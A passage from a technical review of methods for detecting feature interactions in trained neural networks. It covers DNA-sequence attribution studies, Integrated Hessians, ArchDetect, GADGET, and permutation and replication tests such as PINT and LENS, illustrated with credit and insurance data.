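A convolutional network learned this well, with a test AUC of 0.985. The researchers then compared gradients, gradient times input and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation for a reference sequence. In a negative sequence that contained all three motifs, every method gave the three motifs scores of the same sign, so a reader couldn't tell from the maps that GCTCAT and CGCTTG exclude each other.

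An attribution method can correctly give the two rival motifs the same sign. In a sequence with all three motifs, removing either rival makes the label positive, so perfect occlusion scores would be −1 for both. CAGGTC should score 0, because the label stays negative without it, but both gradient methods gave it a negative score. DeepLIFT wrongly gave positive scores to motifs that together make the label negative.

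Comparing samples could have revealed the interaction if the attributions had been accurate. The perfect occlusion score for GCTCAT is 1 when CGCTTG is absent and −1 when it is present. No attribution method can show this reversal in a single map.

Liu and colleagues instead searched a hidden layer for activation patterns that raise the positive class's score, starting from ten random points. They called the variation in each filter's importance across these searches its inconsistency level. *DNN2LR* used a similar idea for samples a year later. The filters for GCTCAT and CGCTTG always had opposite signs and high inconsistency, so the search correctly identified them as interacting. The filter for CAGGTC had low inconsistency, and Liu and colleagues classified it as additive because it takes part in an AND. Strictly speaking, it also interacts, since it has no effect unless one of the other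 motifs is present.

### Checks for each cause

The table lists each cause with the error it tends to produce. A false alarm is disagreement without a meaningful interaction, and a miss is agreement despite an interaction.

| Cause | Usual error | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Attributing a probability | False alarm; also a miss when predictions are very confident | Attribute the logit, or the difference between two class logits |
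| Directions without data | False alarm | Replace the category by another real one |
| Small, rapid ripples | False alarm | Measure the change in output over a realistic step |
| Correlated features with conditional Shapley values | False alarm | Use marginal Shapley values |
| Sampling error | False alarm | Repeat with new random seeds; use the same background for all samples |
| Positions whose meaning changes | False alarm | Align the inputs, or compare patterns instead of positions |
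| Saturation and flat regions | Miss | Change both features by larger steps |
| A partner that never varies | Miss | Count the partner's values among samples that share the feature |
| Gradient changes at right angles to the embedding | Miss | Compare real categories across samples |
| Conflicts that cancel | Miss | Compare scores for both features, including occlusion scores |
| Self-repair | Miss | Remove the suspected duplicates together and separately |
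| XOR in a single attribution map | Miss | Compare the motif's occlusion score with and without its rival |

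## Finding which features interact

A high inconsistency score shows that a feature interacts with another feature, but not which one. *DNN2LR* picks the partner by counting which fields score high in the same samples, but for the function x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, the counts were the same for pairs that interact and pairs that don't. A more direct approach is to change one feature of a sample, hold the others fixed, and see which attributions change.

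### Changing one feature at a time

Greenside, Shimko and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering epistatic feature interactions from neural network models of regulatory DNA sequences*, turned this idea into a method called Deep Feature Interaction Maps. They change a source feature s and record how the attribution of a target feature t responds:

score of t given s = aₜ(x) − aₜ(x with xₛ changed)

The score measures how much the target feature's attribution differs between two samples that share that feature. The second sample is an artificial copy of the first with only the source feature changed, so any difference in the attribution shows that the source interacts with the target. The method computes attributions for the logit rather than the sigmoid output, which excludes interactions that the sigmoid creates.

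In the earlier example, f = 2x₁ + 3x₁x₂ + x₃², the attributions for x₁ differed between the samples (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 2), and either x₂ or x₃ could have been responsible. At (1, 1, 2), gradient times input gives x₁ a score of 5. Setting x₂ to 0 lowers this score to 2, while setting x₃ to 0 leaves it at 5, so x₁ interacts with x₂.

The search also works in the other direction, by changing one feature and checking which other attributions change. Setting x₁ to 0 lowers the attribution of x₂ from 3 to 0 and leaves that of x₃ at 8. Since one backward pass gives the attributions of all features, finding the partners of x₁ takes two passes, however many features there are. Mapping all the interactions takes one pass for the original sample and one for each changed version.

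The two directions can give different scores. For x₁²x₂ at (1, 1), setting x₂ to 0 lowers x₁'s gradient-times-input attribution by 2, but setting x₁ to 0 lowers x₂'s by only 1. With occlusion and fixed baselines, both scores equal the four-point contrast. *ReFeaFi* (2021), a model that predicts the DNA elements that start transcription, comes with a "pair dependency map" of such contrasts. The map compares the effect of removing two positions at once to the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

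Greenside and colleagues first tested their method on 60,000 artificial sequences of 200 bases. A third contained the binding motif of the protein ELF1, a third that of SIX5, and a third both. Two other motifs appeared at random. A convolutional network learned to recognise the sequences with both ELF1 and SIX5, with 100% accuracy on held-out sequences. Among the four kinds of motif, only ELF1 and SIX5 had strong interaction scores with each other, both with DeepLIFT and with gradients. However, as with the AND gate, a network could also have solved the task with a logit that added one term for ELF1 and another for SIX5. The scores therefore describe how this network solved the task, and another network might have solved it without the interaction.

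They also compared the scores on real data with known biology. In a network trained to predict protein binding in human blood cells, the motifs of GATA1 and TAL1, two proteins known to bind together, interacted most strongly when less than 20 bases apart. Some pairs interacted strongly at distances of up to 70 bases, in line with a separate study in which GATA1 mutations affected TAL1 binding up to 75 bases away.

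Another test used DNA variants that change how strongly a protein binds. For all five proteins examined, changing such a variant altered the attributions of nearby bases more than changing a control variant did. The network had learned to predict DNA accessibility without any binding data, so this is good evidence that the scores reflect biology.

Greenside and colleagues looked for interactions that recur across sequences by averaging the score only over sequences with the same source base and the same target base at the same positions. For the yeast protein Cbf1, they averaged over the 5,000 sequences that bind it most strongly and found a strong interaction between a T just before the central binding site and an A just after it. An earlier analysis of the same network had also found this interaction.

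The scores have the same weaknesses as the attributions they are computed from, so Greenside and colleagues recommend using more than one attribution method. Their way of removing a whole motif is also questionable, because they replace each of its bases with a blend of all four in background proportions, which no real sequence contains.

A further weakness comes from changing only one source at a time. Let

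f = x₁ × max(x₂, x₃)

and let all three features be 1. The gradient for x₁ is 1. It stays at 1 when x₂ becomes 0, because x₃ takes over, and the same happens when x₃ becomes 0. The score for x₁ is zero with either source, although x₁ interacts with both.

### Many mutations at once

Changing several features together can reveal backup partners of this kind. In *Uncovering the Mechanistic Landscape of Regulatory DNA with Deep Learning* (2025), Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues make such changes at random with a method called SEAM (Systematic Explanation of Attribution-based Mechanisms). They start from one DNA sequence and usually generate 100,000 variants, each with about 10% of its bases mutated, so any two positions are both mutated in about 1,000 variants.

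SEAM computes an attribution for every base of every variant, typically with DeepSHAP, a fast approximation to Shapley values. It then clusters variants with similar attributions. All the variants come from one sequence, so position 40 is the same site in each, which avoids the problem of shifting positions.

The last step is to find the mutations that separate the clusters. For each cluster and position, SEAM computes the entropy of the bases, a measure of how mixed they are. With a 10% mutation rate, the entropy is about 0.63 bits at a position that doesn't affect which cluster a variant falls in. An entropy near 0 means nearly every variant in the cluster has the same base there, so the cluster's pattern depends on that base. A high entropy means mutations are unusually common there, so the cluster consists of variants in which that site is broken. If one motif's attributions weaken in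 a cluster where another motif is broken, the two motifs probably interact.

Seitz and colleagues applied SEAM to DeepSTARR, a network that predicts how strongly fly DNA activates genes. In one sequence, a single mutation turned a site for the activating protein AP-1 into a site for the repressor TTK, and predicted activity fell drastically. In another cluster, two mutations shifted the AP-1 site by three bases with little effect on predicted activity. The findings changed little when they varied the number of clusters, the clustering algorithm, the mutation rate or the attribution method. These results are the network's predictions, though earlier laboratory work had confirmed several of the mechanisms it learned.

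They also found diffuse attributions that hardly changed between clusters, which they call the background. Subtracting it made the binding motifs stand out more. The background was similar in networks trained on two different measurements of DNA accessibility, so it probably didn't arise by chance during training.

A stable background doesn't rule out interactions, however. At one human promoter, the background followed the proportion of G and C in the sequence, which barely changes when 10% of the bases are randomly mutated. A proportion of 60%, for example, would fall to about 58.7% on average. The background could therefore depend heavily on the overall composition and still look constant.

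### Integrated gradients applied twice

Mutation suits DNA because each position has only three alternatives. A continuous feature such as income has no obvious value to change to. Janizek and colleagues instead ask how much each feature contributed to another feature's attribution. The integrated gradients score φᵢ(x) is a differentiable function of the sample, so they apply integrated gradients again to that score. They call the result Integrated Hessians, after the Hessian, the matrix of a function's second derivatives.

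With a baseline of zero, the first application gives

φᵢ(x) = xᵢ ∫ ∂ᵢf(αx) dα

Differentiating with respect to another feature xⱼ brings out a factor of α:

∂φᵢ/∂xⱼ = xᵢ ∫ α ∂ᵢⱼf(αx) dα

The second application averages this derivative along the line from the baseline to x, with β as the position on the line, and multiplies by xⱼ:

Γᵢⱼ(x) = xᵢxⱼ ∫∫ αβ ∂ᵢⱼf(αβx) dα dβ

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. The order of the two features doesn't matter, so Γᵢⱼ equals Γⱼᵢ. By completeness, the terms for feature i add up to its attribution:

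φᵢ(x) = Γᵢ₁(x) + Γᵢ₂(x) + … + Γᵢd(x)

When an attribution differs between two samples, this sum breaks the difference down by partner. The breakdown is incomplete because the term Γᵢᵢ, which Janizek and colleagues call the main effect, includes part of the interaction. In f = 2x₁ + 3x₁x₂ + x₃², the attribution of x₁ is 2 at (1, 0, 1) and 3.5 at (1, 1, 1). The integral of αβ is 1/4, so Γ₁₂ rises from 0 to 0.75. The other half of the increase goes to Γ₁₁, so the supposed main effect also differs between the samples, rising from 2 to 2.75. The method correctly identifies x₂ as the partner but understates its share of the difference.

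The integral above would be zero for a ReLU network, because the network is piecewise linear. Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU in the trained network with SoftPlus, as in *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis*. The second derivative of SoftPlus is a bump around the point where the ReLU had its kink, and the area under the bump is always 1. Averaging along a line includes this area wherever the line crosses the bump.

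For relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1) with both features equal to 1, the sample lies on a straight part of the function, so the second derivative there is zero, or close to zero with a sharp SoftPlus. But the line from the baseline crosses the kink halfway, and Γ₁₂ is about 0.17. A sharper SoftPlus has a narrower bump in its second derivative, so the average needs more points. For a single layer, Janizek and colleagues prove that the number of points needed grows at most with the square of the sharpness β. In practice they needed fewer than 300 points, and often about 50.

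They compared detectors on simulated data with ten independent features. The outcome was a weighted sum of interactions between 20 of the 45 possible pairs, and the network's predictions correlated with it at over 0.99. To test each detector, they removed the interactions it ranked highest, retrained the network and measured how quickly the error rose. They repeated the test for five kinds of interaction: the product, minimum and maximum of two features, and the hyperbolic tangent and cosine of their sum.

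Integrated Hessians beat four methods on all five kinds of interaction: Neural Interaction Detection, the Hessian at the sample, contextual decomposition and ArchDetect, which is based on four-point contrasts. It did about as well as two much slower interaction indices based on Shapley values. With 500 features, even a rough estimate of these indices for 1,000 samples would have taken about 1,000 hours. All the interactions in the test were between pairs, so the comparison provides little evidence about larger groups.

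One network predicted how cancer cells from leukaemia patients respond to pairs of drugs, using 12,362 samples and 1,235 features. The presence of the drug Venetoclax was the most important feature, but its attribution varied widely among the samples that contained it. Integrated Hessians traced part of this variation to the second drug in the pair. Artemisinin had a strong negative interaction with Venetoclax, which external data confirmed. This interaction tended to be more negative in patients with higher activity in a group of cancer-related genes.

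### Contrasts in two contexts

ArchDetect needs neither derivatives nor a smooth network. It is the detection half of Archipelago, a method that Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, designed for models whose internals are hidden. For each pair of features, it computes the four-point contrast between their actual and baseline values. It does this once with all other features at their actual values and once with all of them at the baseline:

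ωᵢⱼ = ½ [(contrast among actual values)² + (contrast among baseline values)²]

The full formula also divides each contrast by the sizes of the two steps. Simple functions of binary features, all 1 in the sample and 0 at the baseline, show why both contexts are useful.

| Function | Contrast for x₁ and x₂, others actual | Contrast for x₁ and x₂, others at baseline |
|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | 0 |
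| max(x₁, x₂, x₃) | 0 | −1 |
| x₁ × max(x₂, x₃) | 0 | 1 |

The baseline context reveals the interaction in the last function, which single changes failed to reveal. Some interactions don't show up in either context. For example, the function x₁x₂x₃(1 − x₄)(1 − x₅)(1 − x₆) is nonzero only when the first three features have their actual values and the last three have their baseline values, so every contrast that ArchDetect computes for it is zero. Tsang and colleagues assume that groups of more than three features don't interact through such mixtures. They argue that this is reasonable for text, where the baseline is an empty token that should have no special meaning next to a real word.

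ArchDetect then merges overlapping pairs into sets. If x₁ interacts with x₂, and x₂ with x₃, all three go into one set. This catches any larger interaction whose pairs ArchDetect detects, because a group can't interact jointly unless all its subsets do. But merging can also group features that don't all interact jointly, as in x₁x₂ + x₂x₃, where x₁ and x₃ don't interact and no term contains all three.

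The other half of Archipelago gives each set of features an attribution, which is the change in output when those features take their actual values and everything else stays at the baseline. In Tsang and colleagues' tests with human annotations of text and images, these explanations were more interpretable than those of competing methods. In a film review containing "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie", the interaction between "bad" and "awful" is positive, because together the two words lower the prediction by less than the sum of their separate effects. Tsang and colleagues consider a positive score for two insults misleading, and their set attribution is negative. Janizek and colleagues reply that the set attribution measures a group's total contribution, not an interaction. The interaction score is the relevant one for finding which other feature makes a feature's attributions disagree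 across samples.

### Sets of pixels

Images have far too many pairs of pixels to test one by one, so *H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) starts from one pixel and grows a set around it. It divides the image into regions with Segment Anything, a segmentation model, and in each region chooses the pixel with the highest integrated gradients score. It then computes the second derivative of the class logit with respect to this pixel and each other pixel, and adds the pixels whose values are above a threshold to the set. If the set is still too small, it repeats the search from the pixel that interacts most strongly with the first. It normally builds five sets per image.

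To obtain second derivatives from ReLU networks, Mehrotra and colleagues first considered SoftPlus but found that it produced noisy interactions. Their replacement, as printed, jumps from 1 to 0 at the kink, so it can't stand in for ReLU's output. It makes more sense as a substitute for ReLU's slope. Its derivative on either side of the kink is

τ / (z² + τ)^(3/2)

where z is the unit's input and τ sets the width, so the second derivative is again a smooth bump.

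They score each set by averaging gradients in the direction of its pixels along the line from a baseline image, and combining the results over random subsets of those pixels. They compared the resulting maps with those of Archipelago, integrated gradients and several other methods, using four families of image networks on ImageNet and on CUB, a collection of bird photographs. They report that their maps were sparser and more faithful to the networks' predictions than those of earlier interaction methods.

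Such tests measure whether the highlighted pixels matter, which is weaker than showing that they interact. The detection step can also miss interactions for two reasons. First, it uses second derivatives at the image itself, so it can miss interactions in flat regions, as in the XOR network. Mehrotra and colleagues acknowledge that saturation makes these derivatives unreliable as importance scores and use them only for detection, but the later scoring can't recover a pixel that detection missed. Second, it requires a second derivative above a positive threshold, so it excludes pixels that suppress each other's effects, however strongly they interact.

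### Splitting the samples

The methods so far explain one sample at a time or, like SEAM, variants of one sample. But a lender usually wants to know what makes the effect of occupation vary over thousands of applicants. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with GADGET (generalized additive decomposition of global effects), a method that divides the samples into regions where the effects agree.

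Let h(xⱼ, r) be the effect of feature j at the value xⱼ for a sample whose other features are r. The loss of a region at that value is the squared distance of these effects from their average:

L(region, xⱼ) = Σ [h(xⱼ, r) − average of h(xⱼ, r) in the region]²

The sum runs over the samples in the region, and adding up the loss over a grid of values of xⱼ gives the feature's heterogeneity in that region. The effect h must be what Herbinger and colleagues call locally decomposable, meaning that it contains only the main effect of feature j and its interactions with other features. The main effect then cancels, so the loss depends only on interactions. Gradients, centred ICE curves and Shapley values meet this condition.

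To divide a region, the algorithm tries every threshold on every candidate feature. For each split, it adds up the heterogeneity of all the features of interest in the two parts, and it keeps the split with the lowest total. It then repeats the search within each part. The feature used for a split is the likely partner, and the share of heterogeneity that the split removes measures how much of the disagreement this partner explains. GADGET finds one set of regions for all the features of interest, whereas CALM chooses separate regions for each feature.

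Herbinger and colleagues prove that if the candidate features include every feature that interacts with a feature of interest, enough splits reduce the heterogeneity to zero in every region. This guarantee has limited use, because a region with a single sample has no disagreement anyway. How much heterogeneity the first few splits remove matters more. The earlier split of x₁x₂ at x₂ = ½ only halved the spread of x₁'s effect, so it takes several splits to remove the heterogeneity from smooth interactions like this one.

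Abrupt interactions are easier to find. In one simulation, the effect of x₁ was 3 per unit when x₃ was positive and −3 otherwise. Herbinger and colleagues trained a small neural network on 500 samples and applied GADGET to its ICE curves. The algorithm split at x₃ = −0.003, close to the true threshold of 0, and removed 98.6% of the heterogeneity in the effect of x₁. In a second simulation, x₁ was almost equal to x₃, so the ICE curves relied on combinations of values that were nearly absent from the training data. The gradient-based version of GADGET avoids these combinations, and found the correct splitting feature and roughly the correct threshold in both simulations.

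In practice, this version replaces the gradient with a difference in output. It groups samples whose values of xⱼ lie in the same interval, and for each sample it subtracts the output at the interval's lower end from the output at its upper end. Because xⱼ changes between the same two values for every sample in the group, the curvature of xⱼ's own effect cancels exactly when the differences are compared. It doesn't cancel exactly in RHALE, which bins ordinary gradients.

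Choosing one split at a time can miss partners that act only together. Let f = x₁x₂x₃, where each feature is independently −1 or 1 with equal probability. The gradient for x₁ is x₂x₃. Among samples with x₂ = 1, this gradient is still −1 half the time and 1 half the time, so splitting on x₂ removes none of the disagreement about x₁, and neither does splitting on x₃. If x₁ is the only feature of interest, a split on either partner scores no better than a split on an irrelevant feature. With many features, the search also becomes slow and more likely to pick up chance patterns, so Herbinger and colleagues use a permutation test to choose the features beforehand.

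### What each search costs

The table gives the approximate number of times each method runs the network for d features, with the total for d = 100 in brackets. These counts assume one replacement value per feature for Deep Feature Interaction Maps, 100 points for Integrated Hessians and 1,000 samples for GADGET with output differences.

| Method | Partners of one feature | All features | Covers |
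|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Feature Interaction Maps | 2 backward passes | d + 1 backward passes (101) | one sample |
| Integrated Hessians | 100 second-order passes | 100d second-order passes (10,000) | one sample |
| ArchDetect | 4d forward passes (400) | d² + d + 2 forward passes (10,102) | one sample |
| GADGET | 2,000 forward passes | 2,000d forward passes (200,000) | 1,000 samples |

A second-order pass differentiates a gradient again and takes several times as much computation as an ordinary backward pass, though graphics processors can run many of them in parallel. SEAM usually uses 100,000 attribution maps, which is reasonable for a single important stretch of DNA but hardly for every applicant in a data set. H-Sets needs second derivatives for each pixel it searches from, and its regions only make sense for images.

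When a field in tabular data, such as occupation, has a high disagreement score, GADGET is a sensible next step because it shows which partner feature accounts for most of the disagreement over the whole data set. Like CALM, it can split on a correlated feature instead of the true partner. Changing each candidate separately in a few real applicants' records and recomputing the attribution for occupation would show which one the network uses. Deep Feature Interaction Maps do this with little compute for categorical features. ArchDetect is worth the extra compute when several features could stand in for one another, and Integrated Hessians is worth it when the inputs are continuous and have a natural baseline.

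## Whether the interaction is in the data or only in the trained model

Suppose a lender has established that its network combines occupation with region. The interaction may exist only in the network's function, or it may also exist in the process that generates the data, so that being a teacher affects the risk of default differently in the north and the south. Disagreeing attributions are direct evidence only about the network, because attribution methods analyze only the network. That is enough to explain why the network rejected an applicant, but a lender who wants to add a cross feature to a scoring model needs the interaction to exist among future applicants too.

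Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, make the same distinction and warn that even a highly accurate model can contain substantial interactions that the true relationship lacks.

### How training creates interactions

Noise alone is enough to give a trained network's function an interaction that the data-generating process lacks. Suppose an outcome is additive in two features, each 0 or 1, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and there are 100 samples for each of the four combinations. A network flexible enough to match the average outcome in each combination also matches the noise in those averages. Each average has a standard error of 0.1, so their four-point contrast has a standard error of 0.2. With a baseline of 0, the occlusion scores for x₁ = 1 would then typically differ by about 0.2 between samples with x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 1.

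With 50 such features there are 1,225 pairs. If their contrasts varied independently, the largest would typically be about 0.7, more than three times its standard error. Anyone who looked only at the top of the ranking would mistake it for a real interaction. About 61 pairs would pass a significance test at the 5% level by chance. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) therefore suggests controlling either the chance of making any false discovery or the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among those reported.

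More data reduces the errors caused by noise, but it helps much less when features are correlated. If x₂ is a close copy of x₁, then x₁² and x₁x₂ are nearly equal in every sample, so a network can represent a curved effect of x₁ with either. Friedman and Popescu discourage spurious interactions in decision trees by rewarding splits that reuse a feature from higher up the same branch, but this works only for trees. Tsang and colleagues acknowledge that correlations can make Neural Interaction Detection report spurious interactions or miss real ones, and note that other detectors have the same problem.

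The learning algorithm can also produce the same false interaction every time. *Beyond Interaction Scores* (Gao and Sun, 2026) gives an example with two features that are each −1 or 1 and a true function ax₁ + bx₂. A tree that splits on x₂ only where x₁ = 1 outputs a + b, a − b and −a, so its four-point contrast is 2b instead of zero, whatever sample it learns from. Neural networks can also learn false interactions. *Towards Interaction Detection Using Topological Analysis on Neural Networks* (2020) describes a function in which three features interact and a fourth has only a separate, curved effect. A trained network can entangle the two parts, so that all four features appear to interact.

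### Networks trained on different data

High accuracy isn't enough to determine which explanation is right. For each data set, *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) compares the feature rankings of ten models with nearly the same accuracy. In some data sets, one model ranked a feature first and another ranked it 11th out of 20.

In *On the Generalization of Gradient-Based Neural Network Interpretations*, Choi and Farnia tested how much explanations depend on the training samples. They divided image data sets into 2, 4, 8 or 16 parts and trained networks on separate parts. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, smaller parts reduced agreement between the networks' explanations of test images more sharply than agreement between their predictions.

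Their main table reports a less direct measure. They used one network to alter test images and checked how much another network's integrated gradients changed. These are the rank correlations between the attributions before and after the alteration, first for networks trained on half of the data and then for those trained on a sixteenth.

| Data set | ResNet | Vision transformer | MLP-Mixer |
|---|---|---|---|
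| CIFAR-10 | 0.37, 0.28 | 0.31, 0.23 | 0.39, 0.34 |
| Caltech-256 | 0.31, 0.24 | 0.21, 0.15 | 0.31, 0.14 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.12, 0.03 | 0.11, 0.05 | 0.11, 0.03 |

Choi and Farnia reason that the alteration should have little effect if the two networks have similar gradients. But the opposite is just as plausible, since an attack designed for one network tends to work best on similar ones. So the table is weak evidence about how well two networks agree, though it does show that attributions are fragile, and more so with less training data.

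They also prove a bound on how much larger the error in a network's gradients can be on new samples than on its training samples, where the error is the distance from the gradients of the best network of the same kind. The part of the bound that depends on the weights has an extra factor compared with a standard bound for classification. This factor is a sum with one term per layer, and each term is the product of the maximum stretching of all layers up to that one. For five layers that can each double the length of a vector, the factor is 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62. This suggests that reliable gradients need more data than accurate predictions, but doesn't prove it, because both results are upper bounds and the true errors may be far lower. The theorem also assumes activations with bounded second derivatives, which excludes ReLU.

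SmoothGrad brought the gradients of networks with separate training sets closer together by pulling them towards a constant, so heavy smoothing could also erase the differences between samples that indicate a real interaction. When networks started from the same pre-trained weights, their attributions matched almost perfectly on which parts of an image mattered, but the networks shared most of their training, so the match isn't independent confirmation.

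### Scores to expect without interactions

A disagreement score is easier to judge if we know what scores the same training procedure produces when the features are unrelated to the outcome. Herbinger and colleagues estimate these scores with PINT, the permutation procedure that chooses the features for GADGET. PINT shuffles the outcomes among the samples, which breaks their link with the features but preserves the correlations between features. It then retrains the model on the shuffled data and computes the heterogeneity of each feature's effect. It repeats this 100 times and flags a feature if its heterogeneity in the original model exceeds at least 96 of the 100 values.

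Herbinger and colleagues tested PINT on simulated data with 500 samples and four independent features, where the outcome was βx₁x₂ plus noise. They used a support vector machine and repeated each setting 1,000 times. When β was 0, PINT flagged each feature in about 5% of the runs, as intended. As β grew, it detected x₁ and x₂ almost always, and the false alarms for x₃ and x₄ fell to zero. The models trained on real outcomes mainly fit the strong interaction, while those trained on shuffled outcomes still fit random patterns in x₃ and x₄, which raised the threshold for flagging those features.

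Correlation between features can break this error control. In one simulation, x₃ was almost exactly exp(x₂) and the outcome was βx₁exp(x₂) plus noise. The model could learn the simpler product x₁x₃ instead, and PINT flagged x₃ in more than 5% of the runs. Herbinger and colleagues prove that the error rate stays within 5% if the algorithm is no more likely to learn a spurious interaction from the real outcomes than from the shuffled ones. But shuffling removes the main effects as well as the interactions, so PINT can't show how often a network turns a strong main effect into an interaction.

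Friedman and Popescu's earlier procedure keeps the main effects. It fits an additive model F_A, shuffles only the residuals, and adds them back:

new yᵢ = F_A(xᵢ) + [yₖ − F_A(xₖ)]

where k is the sample whose residual i receives. For a yes-or-no outcome, it draws each new outcome at random with the probability from the additive model. The full model, retrained in exactly the same way on these artificial data, then shows how large the interaction scores become when the truth is additive.

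They tested this on 5,000 samples with 100 features, of which five had interactions, three had only main effects and 92 were irrelevant. After they subtracted the average score obtained on ten artificial data sets, the five interacting features stood out clearly. x₆ showed no evidence of an interaction, although its main effect was strongly curved.

Testing every pair with these procedures takes a lot of computation. The smallest possible p-value with B retrained models is 1/(B + 1), so the very small p-values needed after correcting for 1,225 pairs require many models. Gao and Sun calculate that reporting three pairs under their correction would take about 63,000 retrained models, or five days at seven seconds per model.

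### Replication in a second model

Gao and Sun's method, LENS, trains only two models. It splits the data into three parts, trains one model on the first and another of the same kind on the second, and uses the third for testing. The models' outputs are on the link scale, which is the logit for yes-or-no outcomes and the logarithm of the rate for counts.

For two features, let F(a, b) be the average output when every sample has these features set to a and b and keeps its other values. The pair has no interaction if F is additive. To isolate any departure from additivity, LENS makes a table of F and computes

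r(a, b) = F(a, b) − row mean − column mean + overall mean

For a table with two rows and two columns of equal weight, every entry of r is a quarter of the four-point contrast, with a plus or minus sign. The strength of the interaction is the root mean square of the entries. LENS then measures how much of the first model's pattern r₁ the second model's pattern r₂ reproduces:

θ = average of r₁r₂ / average of r₁²

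Identical patterns give 1, and unrelated patterns give about 0. The reproduced strength is θ times the strength in the first model. LENS keeps a pair if its reproduced strength is significantly above the largest of three values: a quarter of the pair's own strength, a quarter of the typical strength over all pairs, and 2% of the standard deviation of the predictions.

In French motor insurance data, the interaction between a vehicle's age and its brand had a strength of 0.151 in the first model. The second model reproduced 78% of the pattern, or 0.118, well above the required 0.038. The interaction between vehicle age and region was the fifth strongest, at 0.060, but the second model reproduced only 3% of it. Each model had learned its own regional corrections for new cars, based on a few hundred to a few thousand cars per region.

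Each pair gets a p-value computed from the samples in the third part, and the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction keeps the false discovery rate at or below 5% in large samples, even though the tests depend on each other. A discovery counts as false if the second model doesn't reproduce the pattern strongly enough. The correction therefore doesn't guard against interactions that both models learn because they use the same algorithm, as in the tree example. The 2% floor is meant to remove these when they are faint.

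Gao and Sun compared methods on simulated data with 20,000 samples and 50 features. One data set was additive, and another had three pairs of interacting features. These results are for boosted trees, averaged over 20 runs.

| Method | Additive data: runs with any pair reported | Three pairs: false share of list | Three pairs: share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| LENS | 10% | 1% | 100% |
| Strength above the floor in one model | 100% | 51% | 100% |
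| Strength above the floor in both models | 100% | 49% | 100% |
| DIAMOND | 90% | 18% | 93% |
| H² with 100 retrained models | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| FAST, with validation loss setting the length of the list | 30% | 85% | 100% |

Requiring an interaction to be strong in both models worked barely better than using one model, because both had learned many interactions from noise. Comparing the patterns did help. With neural networks, LENS found no interactions in the additive data and found exactly the three true pairs in every run.

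DIAMOND, a method from *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models* (2024), is designed to remove main effects from its interaction scores. It also compares real features with artificial copies that carry no information about the outcome. When Gao and Sun tested it on the additive data, nearly all the false interactions it reported were between two features that each had a main effect.

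H² is Friedman and Popescu's measure of the share of F's variation that isn't additive. Because it is a share, it can rank a trivial interaction first. For features that are −1 or 1 with equal probability and a fitted function

f = 10x₁ + x₁x₂ + 0.01x₃x₄

H² is 1/101 for x₁ and x₂ but 1 for x₃ and x₄. The *DNN2LR* score measures absolute gaps, so it avoids this particular problem.

Replication can't distinguish an interaction from its correlated proxies. When Gao and Sun added noisy copies of two interacting features, LENS with boosted trees usually reported two false pairs along with the true one. With neural networks, it reported only the true pair in 56 of 60 runs. LENS also misses interactions that average out over the other features, such as the one between x₁ and x₂ in x₁x₂x₃ when x₃ has a mean of zero.

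The results on credit data give reason for caution when inferring interactions from a credit model's attributions. On HELOC, the full boosted-tree model predicted worse than an additive one, with a log loss of 0.563 against 0.551. LENS selected an average of two of the 253 feature pairs, and adding them to the additive model left its loss unchanged. The selected pairs hardly overlapped between five random splits of the data. Adding all 253 pairs raised the loss to 0.592. On a second data set, which covers credit card holders, adding about five pairs lowered the loss slightly, from 0.4312 to 0.4303.

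### Checking a disagreement score

When attributions for the same feature disagree, a sensible first step is to retrain the network with several random seeds, then on separate parts of the data. Changing the seed tests whether the result depends on the starting weights. But these runs all train on the same data, with the same noise, so only retraining on separate samples can show whether the interaction comes from that noise.

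The comparison should keep the sign of the gap between an attribution and its average. The *DNN2LR* score squares this gap, so two networks could both give teachers high scores even if one raises the attribution in the north and the other lowers it. It is better to compute the unsquared gaps on the logit for the same held-out applicants in both networks and check whether they match.

The next step is to fit an additive model, draw several sets of artificial outcomes from it, and retrain the network on each set with the same settings. If the original score for occupation is no higher than the scores from these networks, it is not evidence of an interaction in the data. When there are many features, an analyst can record the largest score from each artificial data set and compare the original scores with those maxima. This accounts for the search across features without requiring thousands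 of retrained networks, if the scores are on a comparable scale.

Finally, the interaction should improve predictions for samples that were not used to find it. *DNN2LR* selects crosses by their AUC on the same validation samples that supplied the inconsistency scores, so this check needs another set of samples. The additive model must also be flexible enough to fit each feature's own curve. In Gao and Sun's simulations, 83% of the false pairs that FAST selected by validation loss contained one feature with a main effect, and the extra term helped fit curvature that the additive part had missed.

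*Reluctant Interaction Inference after Additive Modeling* (2025) also uses an additive fit as its null model, but adds randomness to the selection instead of setting samples aside, and reports more powerful tests as a result. It also notes that with many correlated terms, the held-out part of a split dataset can be too small to give any p-value.
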